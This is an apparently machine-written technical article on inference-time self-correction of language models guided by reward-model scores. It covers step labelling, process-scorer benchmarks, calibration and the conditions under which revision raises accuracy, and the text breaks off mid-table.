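# Self-correction of language models guided by reward-model scores at inference time

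## What score-guided correction is and why an outside score is used

Score-guided correction is a way to improve the accuracy of a language model's answers at inference time, when the trained model is answering questions, without retraining it. The model writes a complete first draft, and a second model, the scorer, rates the whole draft or its separate parts. The first model then rewrites where the ratings are low, before the user sees an answer. This is one of several methods that use extra computation at inference time. Most research on it uses mathematics, logic puzzles and code, because experimenters can count how many drafts a revision corrected and how many it made wrong.

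### Tokens, samples and steps

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A decoding program turns these numbers into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes again with the longer text as input. The usual conversion is

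$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how much chance enters. At a temperature of 0 the program simply takes the most probable token, and repeated runs give nearly the same answer. Above 0 it draws at random according to the probabilities. Two runs on one question may then part ways at the tenth token, and since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the gap widens: one run sets up an equation, the other tries small cases, and they may end on different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for methods that need such variety.

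A step is one unit of a draft that a scorer can judge alone, such as a line of reasoning or, for a model that operates software, a single action. The draft's formatting mostly determines where steps begin and end. *PRISM* (2026), a correction method, splits the draft at explicit step markers, or at blank lines if there are no markers.

### The basic loop

Calling the answering model the writer, the whole procedure fits in seven lines:

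```
1. draft      <- writer(question)
2. scores     <- scorer(question, draft)
3. if the trigger does not fire on scores: return draft
4. revision   <- writer(question, draft, scores)
5. new_scores <- scorer(question, revision)
6. if new_scores beat scores: draft <- revision, scores <- new_scores
7. if budget remains: go to 3; otherwise return draft
```

The trigger in line 3 is the rule that decides from the scores whether to revise, for example "any step below 0.5". Line 4 can be a local revision, which keeps the steps before the suspected fault and rewrites from there, or a global revision, which rewrites the whole answer with the draft in view. Line 6 guards against revisions that make the answer worse, as measured by the score. *PRISM* runs a similar loop over many drafts at once and loosens line 6, so that a revision with a lower score may still be accepted.

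Scorers differ in what they return. An outcome reward model gives the whole draft one number, which predicts whether the final answer is correct. A process reward model gives each step its own number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained both types and got better results from the process reward model, which they trained on human labels for individual steps. Developers can also label steps automatically by sampling continuations from a step and counting how many reach the right answer, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes. A written-feedback verifier describes in words what is wrong and then gives a verdict. In a correction loop, an outcome reward model's score can show that a draft is suspect but not where to start revising it.

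### A worked example

Take this problem: a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, keeps 18 pencils in the office and shares the rest equally among 6 classes. Each class then loses 4 pencils. How many does a class have left? Suppose the writer drafts five steps and a process reward model returns these invented scores:

1. 14 × 12 = 168 pencils in all. (0.96)
2. 168 − 18 = 150 pencils to share. (0.93)
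3. 150 ÷ 6 = 30 pencils for each class. (0.31)
4. 30 − 4 = 26 pencils after the loss. (0.28)
5. The answer is 26. (0.22)

Three steps score below the trigger of 0.5, but the only error is in step 3, since 150 ÷ 6 is 25. The subtraction in step 4 is correct but uses the wrong number from step 3. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) handles this by defining correctness for the whole draft up to a given step instead of for the step itself, so once an error has entered, the draft counts as incorrect at every later step. A good scorer should therefore give high scores until the first error and low scores from then on. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows one scorer that does this on real drafts and another whose scores became high again after a fatal error.

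The loop rewrites from the first step that scores below the threshold, so it keeps steps 1 and 2. Starting from the lowest-scoring step would mean rewriting from step 5 and leaving the division unchanged. The writer continues from step 2 with 150 ÷ 6 = 25, then 25 − 4 = 21, and gives 21 as the answer. If the new steps score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.94, the lowest score in the draft rises from 0.22 to 0.93. The loop then accepts the revision, the trigger does not fire, and the user receives 21.

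The loop fails if the scorer errs. If step 3 and the steps after it had each scored 0.80, the user would have received the wrong answer, 26. An error in the other direction, such as a score of 0.40 for a step in a correct draft, would have led the writer to rework a good solution and perhaps break it.

### Spending the computation on more samples

Each extra correction pass uses computation that could instead generate new answers. Best-of-N draws N independent answers and returns the one that the scorer ranks highest. If the scorer rates individual steps, those ratings must be combined into one score per answer. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the lowest step rating as the answer's score in its eight-answer test.

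Majority voting needs no scorer. It returns the most frequent final answer among the samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this idea as "self-consistency". It relies on incorrect reasoning leading to many different answers, while different sound arguments reach the same one.

Coverage is the probability that at least one of N samples is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, coverage is $1-(1-p)^N$, so a model that is right one time in five has about 89% coverage with ten samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. One coding model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Best-of-N can never exceed coverage and usually falls short of it, because the scorer doesn't always pick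 a correct sample. Revision isn't bound by this limit, because it can produce an answer that none of the N samples contained.

### Review without an outside signal

A simpler loop drops the scorer and asks the language model to check its own work. Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then reran the procedure under controlled conditions in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompted each model to answer, then to review its answer and write feedback, then to answer again using that feedback. They allowed up to two rounds of correction. The tests were GSM8K (1,319 grade-school math word problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions) and 100 HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts.

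They ran the loop in two versions. In one, the program compared each answer with the true one and stopped as soon as they matched, as two earlier methods named RCI and Reflexion had done. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no outside signal | Stopped by the true answer |
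|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The last column explains the earlier gains. A model that retries only after a wrong answer can never replace a right answer with a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice question even a random second guess is sometimes right. In real use the true answer isn't available, so these figures, which describe a loop that retries exactly when the answer is wrong, are useful only as an upper limit.

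Some of the drops in the middle column represent few questions. The researchers tested GPT-4 on a sample of 200 questions from each of the two larger tests, so its fall on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. Scores also fell for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, with Llama-2 dropping from 62.0 to 36.5 on GSM8K. Rewording the request for feedback did not raise any model's score above that of its first answers. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and on the rest it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also suggested that a request to find problems acts as an extra prompt, which can pull the model away from a good answer.

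Two more of their results are still reasons for caution about self-correction. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated by criticising one another's answers, the group reached 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses in total, while majority voting over nine plain samples reached 88.2%. On a writing task, a published gain from self-correction came largely from a first prompt that did not clearly ask for all of the 20 to 30 required concepts. When the researchers stated the requirement at the start, first drafts included 81.8% of the concepts, and adding a correction loop lowered that to 75.1%.

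### Finding an error and fixing one

When a language model reviews its own answer and fails to correct it, the model may have missed the error, or it may have noticed the error and been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) examined these two problems separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*.

BIG-Bench Mistake is a set of 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 wrote on five puzzle-like tasks, with the first logical error in each chain labelled. A program labelled one task and people labelled the other four. The people agreed almost perfectly, so the errors were not very subtle. Researchers then asked five models to identify the first faulty step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9% overall when it judged each step with a yes or no. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed below 15%, and PaLM 2 reached 24.7% on chains it had written itself.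 The more separate judgments a method required, the more often the models reported errors in flawless chains.

In the second half of the study, PaLM 2 was given the true location of the error. The program kept the steps before the error, resampled the faulty step at temperature 1 until it differed from the original (up to eight tries), and had the model generate the remaining steps at temperature 0. A control repeated this procedure from randomly chosen locations.

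| Task | Wrong answers made right: true location | Wrong made right: random location | Right answers made wrong: true location | Right made wrong: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
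| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the error's location roughly doubled the number of repairs on most tasks and more than tripled it on the longest one, bracket closing, where a random guess seldom lands near the error. The control column shows that a good part of the benefit came from simply trying again. The damage figures are uncertain because most tasks had only 45 chains with a right answer, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the method. Tyen and colleagues calculated that on the shuffled-objects task their procedure would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower that of a model at 99% to 92.8%.

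They proposed a small classifier trained to find errors. When tested on each of five tasks after training on the other four, it beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of them, with a best result of 37.7%. That was well below the 60 to 70% at which, in their simulations, corrections fixed more answers than they spoiled on most tasks. So in 2023, the case for a separate scorer rested more on a diagnosis of the problem than on a working system.

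### How far newer models have moved

Both findings date from models that answered without long private reasoning, and both have weakened. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the BIG-Bench Mistake test with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which located the first error in 64 to 92% of chains, depending on the task, against 17 to 62% for GPT-4. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found that unaided review now helps on average, above all on logic problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. On other tasks, a small net gain can combine many corrections with nearly as many new errors. On a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2% to 35.4% by correcting 10.6% of its answers and making 9.3% wrong. This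 second study had no sampling baseline, so it cannot show whether review was the best use of the extra computation.

The argument for an outside score has therefore shifted from whether a model can check reasoning to whose reasoning it checks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, using each to check its own answers, answers from related models and answers from other model families. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the original accuracy of the model that wrote them (the writer). If a writer is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, accuracy among accepted answers is 0.54/0.66, or 82%. If the checker instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, accuracy is 63%, only about 3 points above the writer's original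 accuracy. Models checking their own work tended towards the second case. Gains were smallest for self-checking and largest when the checker came from a different family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the writer's, the more wrong answers it accepted. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in six small models that answer questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

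Models often still miss their own errors when their text is presented as someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in a model's own answer and in the user's message, and found that 14 models without reasoning training often corrected the errors in the user's message but missed them in their own answers. But when errors the models had made naturally were moved into the user's message, the models corrected them in only 4 to 11% of cases. A scorer that uses the writer's own weights can still help. *PRISM* by default prompts one base model both to write answers and to score them step by step, and its revisions fixed more drafts than they made worse.

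## Training a scorer that can judge single steps

A process reward model is usually an ordinary language model with a different output. Developers insert a marker after each step of a draft, and at each marker the model returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a next word. To train it, they need many drafts in which every step has a label, 1 for sound and 0 for faulty. If $y_t$ is the label of step $t$ and $r_t$ is its score, training reduces the loss

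$$L = -\sum_t \left[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\right]$$

which is small when sound steps score near 1 and faulty ones near 0. Confident mistakes cost the most: a faulty step scored 0.99 adds 4.6 to the loss, and one scored 0.6 adds 0.9. Most step scorers use this loss or a close relative. They differ mainly in where the labels come from, and that determines what a score means.

### Where step labels come from

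The most direct source of step labels is human annotators. Lightman and colleagues released the labels from their 2023 study as PRM800K, in which annotators marked the steps of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems as good, neutral or bad. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that the annotators stopped at the first error, so a scorer trained on the set learns little about how a draft continues after an error. Human marking is also slow and expensive.

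The cheaper method needs only problems with known answers. A program cuts a draft off after step $t$, has a model finish it $K$ times, and compares the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ with the true answer $a^*$. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the two common ways of turning the results into a label:

$$\hat y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad \hat y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_k \, \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

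The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any of them does.

In the pencil problem, step 2 correctly finds 150 pencils to share. With $K=8$, if six of the eight continuations from this step reach the right answer of 21, the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Step 3 wrongly divides 150 by 6 to get 30. If all eight continuations from this step use the 30 and answer 26, both labels are 0. But if one of them rechecks the division and reaches 21, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1, so the hard label marks the faulty step as correct in the training set.

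On hard problems, a sound step can get a 0. If the model finishes correctly from that step only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. Drawing more continuations makes this mistake rarer but makes it more likely that a faulty step is scored as sound. If 5% of continuations repair a faulty step, the chance that at least one does so is 34% with eight continuations and 81% with 32.

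In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust $K$ to the problem, from 32 continuations where the model nearly always succeeds to 128 where it succeeds less than a tenth of the time. Even with only eight continuations per step, Xie and colleagues needed about eight million continuations to label about a million steps.

### Three things a score can mean

A score for a step may estimate any of three quantities:

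- the chance that this particular writer, continuing from here, reaches the right answer;
- the chance that an ideal solver would reach it from here;
- whether the step itself is valid, whatever happens afterwards.

Suppose the writer of the pencil draft is bad at division. The three quantities might then look like this, with invented numbers for the writer:

| Draft up to | This writer's chance | Ideal solver's chance | Is the last step valid? |
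|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: 150 pencils to share | 0.30 | 1 | Yes |
| Step 3: 150 ÷ 6 = 30 | 0.02 | 0 | No |
| Step 4: 30 − 4 = 26 | 0.02 | 0 | Yes, taken alone |

A correction loop that rewrites from the first step scored below 0.5 would wrongly discard step 2, or even step 1, if it used the first column, because a division is still to come. Using the ideal solver's chance, it would correctly rewrite from step 3.

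*GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal solver as one that succeeds from any logically valid point and scores 0 once the draft contains a mistake that will lead to a wrong answer. This definition assumes that the solver continues from the draft without correcting it. A solver that reread the draft and fixed the division would succeed from every row of the table, so its chance of success would no longer show where the error was.

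A draft can also reach the correct final answer despite a faulty step. In the experiments for *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four models wrote 2,052 drafts with correct final answers, and a language model judge flagged a faulty step in 231 (11%) of them. Some of those are probably false alarms, since the same judge had flagged 3 of 100 flawless drafts in an earlier check.

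### Two scorers compared in GLoRe

Havrilla and colleagues measured how much the choice of quantity matters. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to solve grade-school problems from GSM8K and shorter ones from SVAMP. They then trained two kinds of scorer on the models' solutions.

The outcome reward model was trained with every step labeled correct or incorrect according to the final answer. Sound steps in a failed draft were therefore labeled incorrect, and the scorer learned to estimate how likely the model writing the drafts was to succeed. If that model nearly always fails at division, such a scorer gives a division problem a low score before the model has produced a single step. A 7B outcome reward model rejected 42% of the correct solutions to GSM8K's training problems.

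For the stepwise scorer, they drew eight continuations from each step and used the hard label to approximate the ideal solver. They then cleaned up the labels with three rules. If a step was positive, they marked all earlier steps positive. They counted a continuation only if it used the intermediate results it was supposed to confirm. Finally, they balanced positive and negative labels at each position in the draft, because otherwise the scorer learned that early steps are usually good and late ones bad.

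They measured accuracy on test sets in which about half the labels were positive:

| Test | Judging steps: outcome reward model | Judging steps: stepwise scorer | Judging final answers: outcome reward model | Judging final answers: stepwise scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K, 13B | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| SVAMP, 7B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| SVAMP, 13B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

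The stepwise scorer judged steps better than the outcome reward model did, but judged final answers worse. The gap on steps was small on SVAMP, where most problems need three steps or fewer. The step test somewhat favours the stepwise scorer, because the test labels came from the same sampling procedure as that scorer's training data. However, when the researchers labelled 257 steps by hand, their labels matched the sampled ones 94% of the time.

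The outcome reward model's bias explains both parts of the result. The model that wrote the solution usually fails at division, which is good evidence that its final answer to a division problem is wrong but doesn't show which line contains the error.

This suggests using an outcome reward model in a correction loop to decide whether to revise and whether to accept the revision, and a stepwise scorer to decide where to start revising. Havrilla and colleagues used the two models this way in their revision experiments.

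### Measuring how well a scorer locates errors

Most later work tests scorers on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts marked the earliest error in each solution or confirmed that it had none. The problems come from four sources of rising difficulty: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A scorer must name the exact step of the first error, or report that there is no error. Its result is the harmonic mean of two accuracies,

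$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{err}}\,A_{\text{cor}}}{A_{\text{err}} + A_{\text{cor}}}$$

where $A_{\text{err}}$ is the share of faulty solutions in which it names the right step and $A_{\text{cor}}$ is the share of flawless solutions that it passes. The harmonic mean punishes one-sided scorers. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted as a judge, passed 90.5% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but located only 28.2% of the errors, for an F1 of 43.0.

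In a correction loop, the false-alarm rate is $1 - A_{\text{cor}}$ if any flagged step triggers a revision. The detection rate is at least $A_{\text{err}}$ and usually higher, because a scorer that flags the wrong step in a faulty draft still triggers a revision, though one that starts in the wrong place. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that guessing from position alone locates about 19% of first errors on GSM8K and MATH and 22.5% on Omni-MATH, which gives a floor for $A_{\text{err}}$.

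Gan and colleagues used ProcessBench to repeat GLoRe's comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They trained one scorer on final outcomes, one on human step labels, and one on both. The outcome-only scorer picked the best of many answers almost as well as the combined one (74.2% against 74.4%) but was much worse at locating errors (an F1 of 56.2 against 65.8). The scorer trained only on step labels reached an F1 of 58.3, so step labels alone did not account for the gain. The step labels came from only a fifth of PRM800K, and the outcome labels apparently made up for the small number of labeled steps.

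### Noise in sampled labels

The 94% agreement in GLoRe was for grade-school problems and Llama 2. Xie and colleagues repeated the check on the harder problems of PRM800K, with seven Qwen2.5 models producing the continuations, and found that the hard label from sampling matched the human label on only 61 to 67% of steps. Larger models did not produce more accurate labels. A 32B model's labels were 63% accurate, compared with 65.5% for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics. This is probably because stronger models more often notice an earlier mistake and recover from it, so faulty steps receive positive labels.

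In one of their examples, a scorer trained on the raw sampled labels gave 0.89 to a step that treated 481 as prime while factoring 10,101, although 481 is 13 × 37. The same scorer gave only 0.40 to a correct conversion of a base-3 number in another draft. In a correction loop, the first mistake would let an error through, and the second would make the writer rework a correct step.

Xie and colleagues cleaned the labels in two stages. First, a language model checked whether each successful continuation had succeeded by revising the step being labelled. If so, the continuation no longer counted as evidence that the step was correct. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writing the continuations and a 14B model checking them, label accuracy rose from 61% to 71%. Second, they trained a scorer on the cleaned labels and replaced a label with the scorer's score wherever the two differed by more than a set threshold.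 They then retrained the scorer and repeated the cycle, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The second stage works only if a strong disagreement more often means a bad label than a bad score, so the first stage has to come before it.

The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. When the scorer was used to choose among eight answers, accuracy rose much less, from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%. Majority voting reached 75.8%. Taking the model's single most probable answer gave 72.7%, which was better than choosing with the scorer trained on raw labels.

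Zhao and colleagues changed the labelling rule. They divide the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and label the step as good if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that lowers the rate from 0.75 to 0.25 has a ratio of 0.33 and counts as bad, though the hard label would be 1. On a hard problem where the rate stays at 0.125, the ratio is 1 and the step counts as good. The rule still depends on the model that writes the continuations, because a valid step towards a method that the model handles badly also lowers the success rate. Zhao and colleagues also asked a second model to label the same steps, and dropped every solution where the two sets of labels disagreed on any step. This removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 training examples.

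### Drafts that recover from an error

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats a draft as incorrect from its first error onward, even if a later step fixes the error. This rule suits the short solutions of 2023, but newer models often write a wrong line and then correct it within the same draft. A scorer that marks everything after the wrong line as bad would then trigger a revision of a correct answer.

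Gan and colleagues allow for this by having the scorer estimate two probabilities at each step. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into a sound draft, and the repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it resolves an earlier one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the draft is sound after step $t$, then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

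Suppose a draft is sound with probability 0.95 before a wrong division, for which the scorer returns $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The score falls to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.29. If the next line corrects the division, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the score rises to 0.29 × 0.98 + 0.71 × 0.9 = 0.92. Because the formula makes the last score depend on all the earlier steps, a label for the final answer can also train the scores of those steps. When the researchers fixed the repair probability at zero, the F1 on ProcessBench fell only slightly, from 65.8 to 64.5, but ProcessBench tests only whether a model finds the first error, so recognising a repair does little to improve the result.

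A correction loop benefits from such a scorer only if it uses the last score as well as the lowest one. A draft whose score dips to 0.29 and then returns to 0.92 probably needs no revision.

### Scoring a different writer's drafts

A scorer trained on drafts from one model or a few may do badly on another model's drafts. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to judge answers from Google's PaLM 2. The reward model was easy to exploit, and even plain best-of-N picked wrong answers that scored well. They suspected, but did not test separately, that the cause was the difference between GPT-4's solutions, which people had labelled, and PaLM 2's. They then sampled continuations from PaLM 2 and trained on those instead of paying for new human labels.

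In a small direct test in GLoRe, Havrilla and colleagues trained one outcome reward model on solutions from an early version of their 7B model and another on solutions from a later version, then tested both on each version's solutions. On the later version's solutions, the scorer trained on that version was 64% accurate and the other was 58% accurate. On the early version's solutions, the matching scorer was 56% accurate and the other 51%. Both versions had the same base model and worked on the same problems, so further training alone can create a mismatch between a scorer and the model it judges.

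PRM800K is still useful for scoring other writers' solutions. On ProcessBench, which contains solutions from many models, a Qwen2.5-Math scorer trained on PRM800K reached an F1 of 56.5, while Math-Shepherd, a 2024 scorer trained on sampled labels, reached 31.5. Accurate labels on a different writer's solutions may therefore be more useful than noisy labels on those of a closer one, at least for locating errors. The safest course is to label a few hundred drafts from the writer that will be used, check the scorer against them, and check again whenever that writer changes.

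### Calibration

A trigger such as "any step below 0.5" treats the score as the probability that a step is sound. This is justified if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are sound. A scorer can rank steps well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Havrilla and colleagues tried to correct their outcome reward model's tendency to score too low by training it on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each question. The model then gave every question about a 50% chance of being solved at the outset, but it was hardly any better at judging steps.

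Balanced training data changes what a score means. Suppose half the steps in the training set are sound, but 90% of the steps in the writer's real drafts are. If the scorer fits its training data perfectly and nothing else differs, the true odds that a step is sound are nine times the odds that the score implies:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}$$

A step that scores 0.5 is then sound nine times out of ten, and one that scores 0.1 is sound half the time. Soft labels shift the scale differently, since a sound step in a hard problem may have a training label of 0.2.

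Developers need to test a scorer's calibration separately from its ability to detect errors, as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) does. They also need to use real drafts to choose the score threshold that triggers self-correction.

### Scorers that reason before they score

The scorers described so far read a step and immediately return a number. Since 2025, several groups have trained scorers that first write out an analysis. She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to analyse steps from PRM800K and give a yes-or-no verdict, and kept only the analyses whose verdict matched the human label. They trained a 7B model on about 289,000 of these. They then had it write several analyses of the same step and trained it to prefer those that ended in the right verdict. In use, the scorer writes ten analyses of each step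 and averages the probability of "yes" across them.

The scorer reached an F1 of 65.2 on ProcessBench after the first round of training and 70.4 after the second. The Qwen2.5-Math scorer, which was trained on PRM800K without written analyses, reached 56.5. Part of the gain may come from imitating a larger model's analyses rather than from reasoning itself.

GenPRM adds a way to check arithmetic. For each step, the scorer writes an analysis and a short Python program, then reads the program's output before giving its verdict. The 7B version, trained on 23,000 examples, reached 74.3. It also beat a scorer that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same examples to answer yes or no directly, which is better evidence that the reasoning itself helps.

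In *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the scorer judges each step using its own judgments of the earlier steps and the full text of the later ones. It checks whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps use it properly, whether it is correct in itself, and whether it helps answer the original question. Seeing the later steps helps when a step looks wrong but is a trial that the draft goes on to resolve. In the researchers' analysis, the scorer attributed the error to the wrong step in 15.7% of cases when it saw the later steps, down from 37.6% when it didn't. A method that judges steps while the writer is still producing them would have to complete the draft first. A correction loop already has the whole draft, so it only needs extra time to read the later steps.

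Scoring with reasoning takes a lot of computation. With ten analyses per step, a nine-step draft needs 90 analyses, many of them probably longer than the step they evaluate. The same computation could generate a good number of new answers. However, an analysis can give the writer a description of the error as well as its location.

### Training without labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, dispense with both human marks and known answers. They write a plus sign after each step of a draft up to some point and a minus sign after the next step, and read off how probable an ordinary language model finds those signs. If $p_t$ is the probability of a plus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

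$$S(j) = \log(1-p_j) + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t$$

If a three-step draft has plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first error is at step 1 with probability 0.10, at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and at step 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The draft has no error with the remaining probability of 0.22.

This is a weak judge on its own. The researchers improved it by joining many marked drafts into a single text, so that the model judges each draft in light of the others. They trained a scorer to propose the error positions that make the whole text most probable. The text also became very probable when every draft had its error at the same position, so they had to correct for this shortcut. The finished scorer judges one draft at a time.

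The trained scorer beat the untrained judge on all four parts of ProcessBench, with F1 rising from 49.8 to 58.3 on the easiest and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest. These scores are still below those of the best scorers trained with labels. In best-of-8 selection, however, it averaged 60.1%, while eight published scorers and a ninth that the researchers trained on human labels all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%.

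Some of those scorers are more than 40 points apart on ProcessBench, so a good best-of-N result is very weak evidence that a scorer can find an error. Error-location results are a better basis for choosing a scorer for local revision.

### Results up to November 2026

The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench. For the unsupervised scorer, it is the mean of the four published subset scores.

| Scorer | Source of labels | Date | F1 |
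|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Sampled continuations | 2024 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Sampled continuations, filtered by a model | January 2025 | 73.5 |
| She and colleagues, 7B | Human labels with written analyses | March 2025 | 70.4 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B | Sampled continuations, cleaned | January 2026 | 57.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 7B | Relative progress, analyses and code | 2026 | 74.3 |
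| Gadetsky and colleagues, 14B | None | May 2026 | 48.4 |
| Gan and colleagues, 4B | Human labels and final outcomes | September 2026 | 65.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 14B | A teacher model's analyses, then human labels | November 2026 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | No special training | Model of 2024 | 87.9 |

Small trained scorers improved by only about two points between January 2025 and November 2026, although the later ones needed far less training data. All of them still score below o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model that had no special training for the task. On 200 of the easier ProcessBench items, the judge in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* identified the first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and accepted 97 of 100 flawless ones. The main reason to train a small scorer now is that it costs less per draft.

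Harder tests still separate the strongest models. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used Hard2Verify rather than ProcessBench, because ProcessBench solutions are much shorter than those of current reasoning models. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions to open-ended competition problems, with every step labelled by people. Its measure, balanced F1, combines the share of faulty steps that a judge flags with the share of sound steps that it passes, so the scores are not comparable with those from ProcessBench. In August 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. The best process reward models score between about 35 and 60. Of the steps that Opus 4.6 flagged, 81.7% were faulty, but it missed more than a third of all faulty steps.

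Combining several judges recovers many of the missed errors. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b listed faults independently, then agreed on a common list. They outscored Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8 to 16% of the cost of running Opus 4.6.

For agents that use software tools, finding the first error is harder than recognising that a step is bad. On *AgentProcessBench*, a test published in March 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One early mistake can make many later actions wrong, and those are easier to recognise than the mistake that caused them.

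## Deciding which outputs to revise

Whether a round of revision raises accuracy depends on which drafts the trigger selects and how often the language model corrects wrong drafts or introduces errors into correct ones. A short formula combines these factors, and developers can estimate every quantity in it from a few hundred labelled problems.

### The condition for a gain

Let $p$ be the accuracy of the drafts. The trigger flags a share $t$ of the wrong drafts (the detection rate) and a share $f$ of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). Revision then corrects a share $r$ of the flagged wrong drafts (the repair rate) and spoils a share $b$ of the flagged correct ones (the damage rate). Suppose the loop returns every revision without checking it. Repairs add $(1-p)\,t\,r$ to accuracy and damage subtracts $p\,f\,b$, so one round changes accuracy by

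$$\Delta = (1-p)\,t\,r - p\,f\,b$$

Take a scorer with $t=0.80$ and $f=0.15$, and a writer with $r=0.30$ and $b=0.40$. For 1,000 drafts, the counts at two levels of draft accuracy are:

| | $p=0.70$ | $p=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 300 | 100 |
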